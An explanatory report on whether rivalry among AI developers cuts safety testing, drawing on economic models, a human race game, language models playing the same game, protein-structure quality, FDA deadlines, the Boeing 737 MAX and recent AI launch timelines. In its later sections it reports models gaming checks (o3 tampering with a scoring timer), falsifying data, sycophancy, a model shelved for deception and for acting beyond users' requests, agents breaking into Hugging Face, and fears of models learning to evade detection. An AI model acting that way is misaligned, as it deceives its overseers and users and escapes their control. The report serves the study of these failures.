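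Frontier developers are close in capability, so knowing more about each other's abilities could make them hurry. But a lead of a few days seems to be worth little in most AI markets, so winning the race matters less and the danger is smaller. The effect also depends on what developers learn, since news that a rival already has a finished model can make waiting safer.

Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms facing a common disaster, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, which means holding the growth of AI abilities to the speed at which safety work advances. Secrecy may also lead a developer to race against a rival that is making little progress. According to Emery and colleagues, the Manhattan Project put speed before safety partly because Americans were uncertain about Germany's progress toward a nuclear bomb. But the project kept taking unnecessary risks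 even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so better information would not have prevented all of them.

In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani studied secrecy directly by modeling firms that make progress in random jumps their rivals can't see. Early in such a race, the main waste is likely to be duplicated work, and preemption is more likely later on. Developers test a near-final model at the very end, so secrecy would probably do its harm during that testing.

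When rivals' progress is secret, the number of rivals matters even if it does not affect a follower's share. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance of launching in any given week. A developer that tests for three weeks has a 27% chance of being beaten if it has one rival and a 61% chance if it has three. If the developer could see that no rival had a finished model, its risk over those three weeks would not depend on the number of rivals.

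### People who fall behind

Theory leaves it unclear who is under the most pressure. In Emery and colleagues' model, the weaker team cuts more corners, while in the release example a slower firm can follow without rushing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company in a technology race against one other person.

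In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead when the race ended won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them.

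Only the winner of a race risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always played Unsafe, and half that for a winner who had played Unsafe half the time.

The table shows the players' incentives as expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules. The last column gives the average share of Unsafe choices they made from the second round on.

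| Highest chance of a setback | Both always Safe | One Unsafe choice against a player who is always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 | 56% |

A player can win the whole prize from a careful opponent with one Unsafe choice, just as releasing a moment earlier wins the larger market share in the release example. That choice is tempting even when the highest risk is 90%, because one Unsafe choice out of nine carries only a 10% chance of a setback. But if both players keep trying to get ahead, they can lose nearly everything.

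The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found no difference. A player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict Unsafe choices either. Members of the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, so people did respond to the danger, but weakly.

The finding in the paper's title comes from a later search through the data and is fragile. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern was the opposite, with players who were ahead more likely to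 choose Unsafe again.

The other player's last move was a better predictor. Among people who had just played Safe, seeing the opponent play Unsafe raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by more than 80%, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 65%. In another analysis, which accounted for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, the effect was less than half as large and just short of statistical significance. Still, the finding suggests that one player's rushing can lead the other to rush, even when neither is far behind.

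A game played for £2 can show which features of a race people respond to when the rules are the same for everyone, but not how many days of testing a company would give up. Many people take part in a developer's release decision, including some employed to object, and far more money is at stake. Setbacks in the game hurt only the player who took the risk. All the participants had a rival, so the experiment could not measure the effect of having one.

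### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People varied widely, but most of the models kept to a narrow range of behavior, so even a model whose average matched the human average was a poor stand-in for a group of people.

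Changing one sentence in the instructions to describe the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models may also have had trouble following the race. When the researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules almost perfectly but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the comparison, which would probably do better.

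Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. When the instructions didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when last and 20% when leading, a pattern that resembles fear of falling behind. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position. When the instructions made GPT-5-nano more willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last. That may only reflect the rules, since players who choose Unsafe more often are more likely to be in the lead.

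The number of players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano's share of Unsafe choices was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's was 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding a player also changed the payoffs in each round and made the instructions longer, so even a clear trend could not have been attributed to the extra rival alone.

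## Whether rivalry lowers quality where quality can be measured

Games played for £2 show how people respond to a rival, but the players produce nothing whose quality can be checked. Most real products are also hard to compare, because a rushed one and a careful one usually differ in other ways. Structural biology is an exception, because scientists upload each protein structure to a database that scores it by fixed rules. These scientists race to publish, and those who come second lose about a fifth of their citations.

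### How long to let a project mature

Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, modeled researchers who each make a breakthrough in private and then decide how long to develop it before publishing. Waiting improves the work but gives a rival more time to publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, added an earlier step, in which scientists decide how much to invest in getting a project started.

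Suppose there is a chance $g$ that a rival has started the same project. The scientist doesn't know when the rival began, only that it was at most a time $\Delta$ before or after her own start. Coming second costs her a share $\ell$ of the credit. If $Q(m)$ is the quality of the work after time $m$ and $r$ is the discount rate, these assumptions imply that both scientists publish when

$$\frac{Q'(m)}{Q(m)} = r + \frac{g\,\ell}{\Delta\,(2 - g\,\ell)}.$$

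Without a rival, the last term is zero, which leaves the lone firm's rule from Qi's example. A possible rival has the same effect as a higher discount rate. With Qi's quality curve and discount rate, and a 21% loss from coming second, the formula gives:

| Chance of a rival | Rival's start time, relative to one's own | Time spent | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 50% | Up to 1 unit earlier or later | 2.01 | 0.87 |
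| 100% | Up to 1 unit earlier or later | 1.72 | 0.82 |
| 100% | Up to 0.5 units earlier or later | 1.38 | 0.75 |

When Qi's firms could see each other and react, the same 21% loss brought the first release forward to 0.97. The race is milder when firms act in secret because releasing slightly sooner only slightly raises the chance of winning, whereas a firm that knows when its rival will release can win outright by releasing just before. AI developers are probably between these two cases, since they hear a good deal about each other's plans but don't know the exact dates.

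A project's importance isn't in the formula and matters only through its effect on rivalry. Scientists invest more in starting projects that many people will cite, so important projects are more likely to have rivals. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their most important projects worst.

Bobtcheff and colleagues also find that, in their model, the less efficient of two researchers always rushes more, giving ideas less time to mature.

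### What happened to the most promising proteins

To find a protein's shape, a scientist grows crystals of it, fires X-rays at them and builds a model that fits the resulting pattern. Patience helps throughout, since better crystals give sharper data and repeated adjustments give a better fit. The Protein Data Bank calculates or checks several measures of the result, so authors can't inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three:

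- Resolution is the smallest distance that the data can distinguish, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter).
- R-free shows how badly the model fits a portion of the data, usually about 10%, that the scientist set aside while building it.
- The third measure counts places where the protein chain bends at unrealistic angles, which usually means that the model is wrong there.

They also needed to know how promising each project had looked at the start, so they predicted its citations from facts available beforehand, such as the organism, the type of protein and how many papers had already discussed it. They didn't use actual citations because those partly reflect who wrote the paper and how well it was written. The prediction is rough and explains about 18% of the variation in citations.

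They then used 16,215 first-of-their-kind structures from university and company labs to compare very promising projects (the 90th percentile) with unpromising ones (the 10th). The promising projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to end up in a race, against a base rate of about 6%. Scientists finished them about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

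When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the promising ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise simply because careless scientists prefer exciting projects. The difference in time spent on the projects was smaller in this comparison and no longer statistically significant. Their measure of time also leaves out the months spent growing crystals, because it starts when the scientist collects the X-ray data.

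### Laboratories with less reason to race

A more serious objection is that promising proteins may be harder to work on. Larger proteins do get lower scores. Adjusting for size triples the share of the variation in quality that the analysis explains, but it shrinks the gap in quality between promising and unpromising projects by only about 10%. Size isn't the only source of difficulty, so Hill and Stein looked for scientists who worked on similar proteins without the same need to be first.

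The structural-genomics consortia serve as a comparison group of labs that compete less. These publicly funded groups set out to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and share the results. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs. If promising proteins are just harder to work on, both kinds of lab should do worse on them, but if competition is the cause, the drop should be larger in the labs that compete.

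| Promising projects, compared with unpromising ones | University and company labs | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower | 0.4 |

The groups that cared less about priority spent longer on the important proteins, as one would expect if those proteins need more work, while the competing labs spent less time on them. Hill and Stein attribute the 0.4 in the last column to competition, and consider it a cautious estimate because the structural-genomics groups may have felt some competition too. On resolution alone, 0.4 standard deviations is roughly 0.2 ångströms. Drug designers need a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or better, which about 35% of the competing labs' structures don't reach.

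This comparison is good evidence that competition lowers quality, though the two kinds of lab differ in other ways. The structural-genomics groups had larger teams and mostly worked on smaller proteins. If large teams are especially good at hard proteins, some of the 0.4 comes from their skill rather than the absence of a race. But the two kinds of lab did equally well on unpromising proteins, so a general difference in skill can't explain the result.

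Hill and Stein found that labs that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were no worse. They suggest that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that recorded races are a very noisy measure of that fear. As a check, they compared human proteins, which attract more competitors because of their medical uses, with proteins from other organisms. The human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and scientists finished them about two months sooner, with quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. If the extra recorded races accounted for the whole quality gap, a certain race would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is not believable. Either recorded races capture only a small part of the competition, or human proteins score lower partly for some other reason.

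### Faster work and skipped checks

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment asking 309 structural biologists to imagine having preliminary results for a project. They told some that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar and others that almost certainly nobody was. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those without one.

Biologists with a rival planned only slightly fewer checks than those without one, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions that included repeating key experiments and proofreading the paper. The drop was somewhat larger, between 5% and 10%, for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, people in every field expected to finish sooner if they had a rival, and those in most fields also reported doing fewer checks.

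The answers suggest that much of the time saved comes from working faster or putting other projects aside. However, people may not like to admit that they would skip checks, and fewer than one in ten of the researchers contacted for the wider survey completed it.

### Repairing rushed work later

Rushing matters less when others can easily improve the work. Other scientists later improved many of the rushed structures, which closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1.

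Repeating the work was also expensive, because a better structure usually requires new crystals and new data. At $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the database opened in 1971. Other costs per structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The high estimates count every repeated structure, including those that were no better than the original. Even the low estimates assume that scientists would not have repeated the work if the first team had taken its time, although some improvements probably came from better equipment. The estimates leave out the cost of delays to drug development.

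Some rushed work is easier to repair. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, an ornithologist who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species. If he had rushed it out with half as many species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating any of his work. Testing an AI model is more like Sibley's survey, since testers can resume after a launch where they left off. The main danger of stopping early is the harm that users and criminals can do with the model in the meantime.

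### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Poor-quality protein structures rarely hurt anyone, so research on drug approvals is more relevant to safety, although it measures the effect of time pressure, not rivalry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no competitor that might approve a drug first, but since 1992 it has had deadlines for its reviews. The deadline was six months for urgently needed drugs and twelve months for others, with the latter eventually cut to ten. If the FDA missed too many deadlines, it risked losing the industry fees that paid for many of its staff.

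Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first showed that the deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's drug approvals. For urgently needed drugs still under review, the approval rate was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and it fell once the deadline passed. There was no such peak before 1992.

They then followed 337 drugs after approval, comparing those the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. For drugs approved near a deadline, the odds of a serious new safety warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Both estimates are very uncertain because such events are rare. The standard errors imply ranges of roughly 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

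Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm came from the last steps of the review. FDA staff had told government inspectors that deadlines made them rush to finish drug labels, which tell doctors about a drug's risks and who should not take it. The agency also consulted its outside advisers about fewer drugs once it had deadlines. In AI testing, the last steps are repairs and retests, so a company that fell behind but kept its launch date would cut those short first.

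Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute these results in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say the data contained several clear errors and the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found no statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. The FDA had already objected to a 2008 study of the same question by Carpenter and other co-authors. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency said it could not reproduce the numbers, and one of its officials said the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are a small and possibly unusual comparison group. The FDA had an interest in defending its approvals, but these objections are serious enough to make the figures of 3.27 and 6.92 weak evidence.

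Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) avoid part of this problem in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* by studying dates unrelated to any particular drug. They found that approvals surge at the end of each month, in December and before major national holidays. In their data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than twice that month's share of the year. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed the most.

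Their explanation is that regulators try to finish pending reviews before a break and review the last few drugs less strictly. The holiday evidence is more convincing than the evidence from official deadlines because holidays fall on different dates in different countries, and a drug is unlikely to be more dangerous just because its review ended near one. Companies might still time their applications so that certain drugs are decided at the end of the year. The drug studies make it plausible that hurrying a safety review does harm, but they don't establish how much.

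### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case involving rivalry, haste and safety. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with new engines that used much less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane, which would have taken years longer. In the summer of 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, placed a very large order with Airbus. Within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead.

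The 737 MAX's new engines were larger and sat farther forward, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The US House transportation committee found in its 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, that pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule.

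Before ordering, airlines could compare the two planes' prices, fuel consumption, and how much retraining their pilots would need. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training, so it had a strong reason to play down anything new about the plane. But the airlines had no practical way to see that one bad sensor could bring the plane down.

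One case can't show how much of this was due to rivalry. Nobody knows what Boeing would have built without the A320neo, and the investigators also blamed the company's culture and a regulator that had delegated much of its work to Boeing's own employees. People study the MAX because it crashed, and no one investigates the planes that were launched in response to a rival and flew safely. Airbus was in the same race, and its plane had no comparable disaster. The case does show that a firm may take such a risk even when it will bear much of the loss itself, since the crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion.

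### Where rivalry improved quality

Software companies seem to repair security flaws sooner when they face competition. Products from different companies often have the same flaw because they share code. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) used these shared flaws to compare how quickly companies released a repair, known as a patch. Companies were faster when more of their direct competitors had the same flaw. They were also faster when the flaw affected companies in other markets, which suggests that part of the pressure came from the flaw becoming public.

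Customers can tell whether a supplier has released a patch more easily than they can tell how well it works. The study measured only how quickly companies released patches, and it covered flaws in products they had already shipped. Competition could make a company release a product too early and then repair it quickly, so this finding doesn't contradict the one from biology.

English hospitals provide a better test because they competed under two sets of rules. In the 1990s they competed for contracts with the public bodies that paid for treatment. Buyers could see prices and waiting times, but nobody published each hospital's death rate. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals with more competitors reduced their waiting times, but more of their heart-attack patients died. It concluded that these hospitals had cut back on care that buyers couldn't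 see to improve what buyers could see.

In 2006 the government let patients choose their hospital and fixed prices so that hospitals could no longer win patients by being cheaper. Patients also had more information about quality. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that competition saved lives this time, with death rates falling more where patients had more hospitals to choose from and no rise in costs. Since the government changed both prices and information, one can't say how much each contributed. But the 1990s results alone show that competition improved the visible part of a hospital's work while damaging the hidden part.

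### What customers can see before they choose

Whether rivalry raises or lowers quality therefore seems to depend largely on whether customers can observe quality before they choose. If they can, a firm that rushes out a poor product loses them to a rival with a better one. Otherwise, the firm gains customers by releasing early or charging less, and loses few by being careless.

Competition lowered the quality of protein structures even though anyone can look up their quality scores, because scientists give so much credit for being first and nobody has a better version to use when the first one comes out. Measuring quality therefore protects it only if customers are also willing to wait for the better product or switch to it later. AI customers often are, judging by how quickly frontier models lose revenue to newer ones.

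Rivalry should therefore push AI developers to improve whatever customers notice in the first days of use. A coding model that often breaks programs will soon lose business, so its developer has good reason to test for this even when a competitor is close behind. Customers are less likely to notice rare faults. A customer who tries a model on 50 tasks would notice if it falsified data in 36% of them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Apollo Research's simulated task, but could not tell a rate of 0.17% from 1%. System cards give customers some of this information, but the company selling the model writes them.

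For the most dangerous abilities, information about safety may not be enough to make buyers choose safer models. A company that buys a model to write software loses little if the same model would also help a stranger make a biological weapon, so it has little commercial reason to pay more or wait longer for a safer one. Patients choosing a hospital had a stronger reason to care about quality because their own survival could depend on it.

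## What the record of AI launches shows

Customers can rarely see a model's most dangerous faults before they buy, so finding them depends on who tests the model before release and how long they have. Since early 2025, developers and outside evaluators have published enough dates to compare launches with the theory. Outside testers have usually had between a few days and four weeks. The cause of these short testing times is harder to establish, because competition grew in the same years that developers automated much of their testing and began releasing models more often.

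### How long outside testers have

Many of the dates come from METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether frontier models could cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and three weeks later it reported having had the same amount of time with Claude Opus 5.5. The table also includes other releases for which an evaluator or developer gave the length of the testing period.

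| Release | Outside evaluator | Time with the model | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 27, 2025 | METR | Access from one week before release | Release day |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 16, 2025 | METR, according to OpenAI | 15 days of work | Release day, with a section added eight days later |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | Access from four weeks before release | Release day |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1, 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Release day |
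| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Release day, with later corrections |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 22, 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Release day |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17, 2026 | SecureBio | Access from 22 days before release | Release day |

These windows are far shorter than the six months that testers had with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but they haven't shrunk steadily since early 2025. METR had more time with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5. The entries aren't fully comparable, because some count the days an evaluator could use the model and others count the days from first access to release.

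A testing window measured up to the release date can look longer than it was, because the developer also needs time to act on what evaluators find. According to Lucas Sato of METR, the organization sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, six days before the release. When SecureBio found a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI took seven days to supply new candidates, so six days would not have been enough for that repair, let alone a retest.

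Evaluators also often test a version that differs from the released one. METR tested earlier snapshots of GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini. Its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 also came from an early snapshot and are dated September 23, almost seven weeks before METR published them (METR, 2026). For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, OpenAI gave METR the final version (METR, 2026).

Developers rarely publish how long their own teams had with a near-final model, although those teams probably do most of the testing. For outside testing, the dated list on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes evaluations in partnership with only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. METR tested DeepSeek's models without the company's help, and its report on R1 came out about six weeks after the model did. The developers that give outsiders the least time may therefore be missing from the table.

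Even where the number of days is known, it is a poor measure of how much the evaluator learned. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and supplemented this with its own tests. An evaluator with that much information may learn more in two weeks than one without it would in two months, if the information is accurate.

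### The Financial Times report

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. Some testers had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI released five days after the report. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

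The sources in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* blamed competition, saying OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. This is the most direct evidence that rivalry has shortened a testing window, because it comes from people who saw the process. But the sources were anonymous, and testers know more about how many days they had than about why executives chose the launch date.

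They also complained that OpenAI had not fully kept its promise to test specially trained versions of its models, which can reveal what an expert with the right data could get a model to do. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only for older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected to testing snapshots instead of the model that the public would get.

In its replies, OpenAI did not deny that the testing window was shorter. It said that automated tests had made the work faster and that the snapshots were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that nobody had set a standard for when to test specially trained versions. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the company's updated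 Preparedness Framework.

The system card for o3 supports part of each account. METR's work took 15 days, so not every outside group had less than a week. But METR called this a relatively short time, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported, and expected that the model would have performed better with more effort from testers. Rushed tests of dangerous abilities therefore tend to err on the unsafe side, making a model look less capable than it is.

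Even so, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. On a task to make a chip run a calculation faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer. Two weeks were enough to catch behavior that common, but probably not to find everything that triggers it.

The six months that OpenAI spent on GPT-4 aren't a fair standard for every later model. In 2022 the company had fewer testing tools, knew less about what to look for and had no rival selling a comparable model. But the Financial Times quoted a GPT-4 tester who said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the testing. If similar abilities in o3 would have taken as long to find, no outside evaluator had enough time to find them.

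### An update that passed its tests

Two weeks after the newspaper's report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning its responses were geared to pleasing users even when this was bad for them. It endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

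OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had made several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model then went through the usual checks. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the trial users' positive reactions. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

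Running the same tests for longer would have made little difference, and a longer trial would mostly have collected more approval from people who enjoyed the flattery. Extra time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to find out what was bothering its experts and write a test for that, as it did after the withdrawal.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention a rival or suggest that the company was hurrying to beat one. Competition may still have contributed indirectly. A company competing for users has a reason to reward its model for whatever users approve of, and flattery is most pleasant in the first days of use. This would fit the pattern in English hospitals, where competition improved what buyers could see at the expense of what they couldn't, but competition's role here is a guess.

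The episode also led OpenAI to change its policy. It had used its tests for deception and false statements mostly to track progress, not to stop a launch. In May 2025 it promised to let such problems block a release, even when they were hard to measure and users liked the model. It also planned to try some models on volunteers before launch, which would add a step to testing.

### Safety reports that came late

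Outsiders learn about most tests from a model's system card, so if the card is late they can't judge the launch when it happens. This was a common complaint in 2025:

| Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research, February 2, 2025 | February 25 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | April 16 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 14, 2025 | None | |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 9, 2025 | August 20 | 42 days |

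The companies gave explanations for some of these. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and didn't need its own card. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and planned to publish a report when the model became generally available. But the public, including criminals, could already use the experimental version.

A late report suggests that the company put the launch date ahead of the paperwork. One would expect that from a company in a hurry, but a careless company with no rivals might do the same. A late report also doesn't prove that the testing was short, because the company may have finished its tests on time and written them up afterwards.

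By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were routinely publishing their system cards on release day. Competition hadn't eased, so it alone can't explain the earlier delays. Preparing a report in advance is a smaller burden than delaying a launch, and since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to publish one by release day. Cards published on time can still be incomplete, as OpenAI's corrections to the GPT-6 Astra card show.

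### Four launches in a week and a "code red"

In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 19th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. At least one of them was probably watching the others. But launch dates can cluster without anyone cutting testing. This happens in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's model, and it can also happen when a developer has a finished model waiting.

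Outside testing of at least one of the four had begun earlier. METR had already studied failed attempts by an earlier snapshot of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it could build on its work on GPT-5 from that summer. METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR judged this a low-risk, incremental improvement, based partly on statements from OpenAI that it had not verified, such as an assurance that training hadn't pushed the model to hide its reasoning.

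The cluster of launches did make it harder for outsiders to examine models after release. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a review of OpenAI's model and its 27-page system card, was finished when Opus 4.5 came out, and the reviewer expected to need several days to sort through the new model. When four models arrive in a week, each gets less outside scrutiny while people are deciding whether to use it.

Gemini 3 Pro had a more visible effect inside OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal and The Information reported that on December 1 Sam Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising and shopping agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. According to the Journal, executives had overruled some employees who wanted to delay the release to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business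 products, told reporters that the model had been in development for months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week.

This is the clearest case of a rival's launch changing a developer's plans. It is weaker evidence about safety testing, because the employees reportedly wanted time to improve the model, which might have meant its safety, its coding ability or both. The projects that Altman postponed were also commercial.

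OpenAI was also adding precautions in the same two weeks. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that, as of December 10, the company was preparing for new models as if each could pose a high risk. It had already treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this way in biology, giving it the same safeguards as GPT-5. Assuming high risk can save time as well as add safety, because the developer can switch on safeguards without waiting for a test to show that a model is dangerous. This only works if the safeguards are good, and testing them still takes time.

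### When OpenAI held a model back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, it confirmed that it had dropped the plan, hours after The Wall Street Journal reported the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company did so because the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

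OpenAI had a lot to gain from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 only six days before the announcement. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have. If each week of delay costs 3% to 5% of a model's lifetime revenue, as the OpenRouter figures suggest, OpenAI gave up between about 7% and a third of that revenue, minus what GPT-6 Astra earned in the meantime. Those earnings could be large, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still one of the best models on sale.

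This decision can be explained by a model in which the developer bears much of the harm, but not by a simple preemption game, in which the firms would have launched. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, another incident involving an AI model known to deceive people would have seriously harmed the company. Its leaders were also arguing publicly for restraint. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

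Outside experts mostly approved. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit but objected to a private company making such a decision alone. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the model missed the company's standard by a little or a lot.

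The case also became public through a leak. OpenAI might have announced it anyway, but developers have no general duty to report the models they decide not to release, so there could be many more such decisions than the public knows about. Developers could equally have released many models after results that were nearly as bad.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 while SecureBio was still retesting the repaired candidates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have felt some pressure, since it launched about a week after its rival, but it waited for the final report before releasing the model.

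It is harder to judge whether the new model is safer than the one OpenAI shelved. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned in the same set of reactions that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. METR raised a similar worry about OpenAI's models in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating reassuring in one respect, because it was open enough for people to notice. METR said it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

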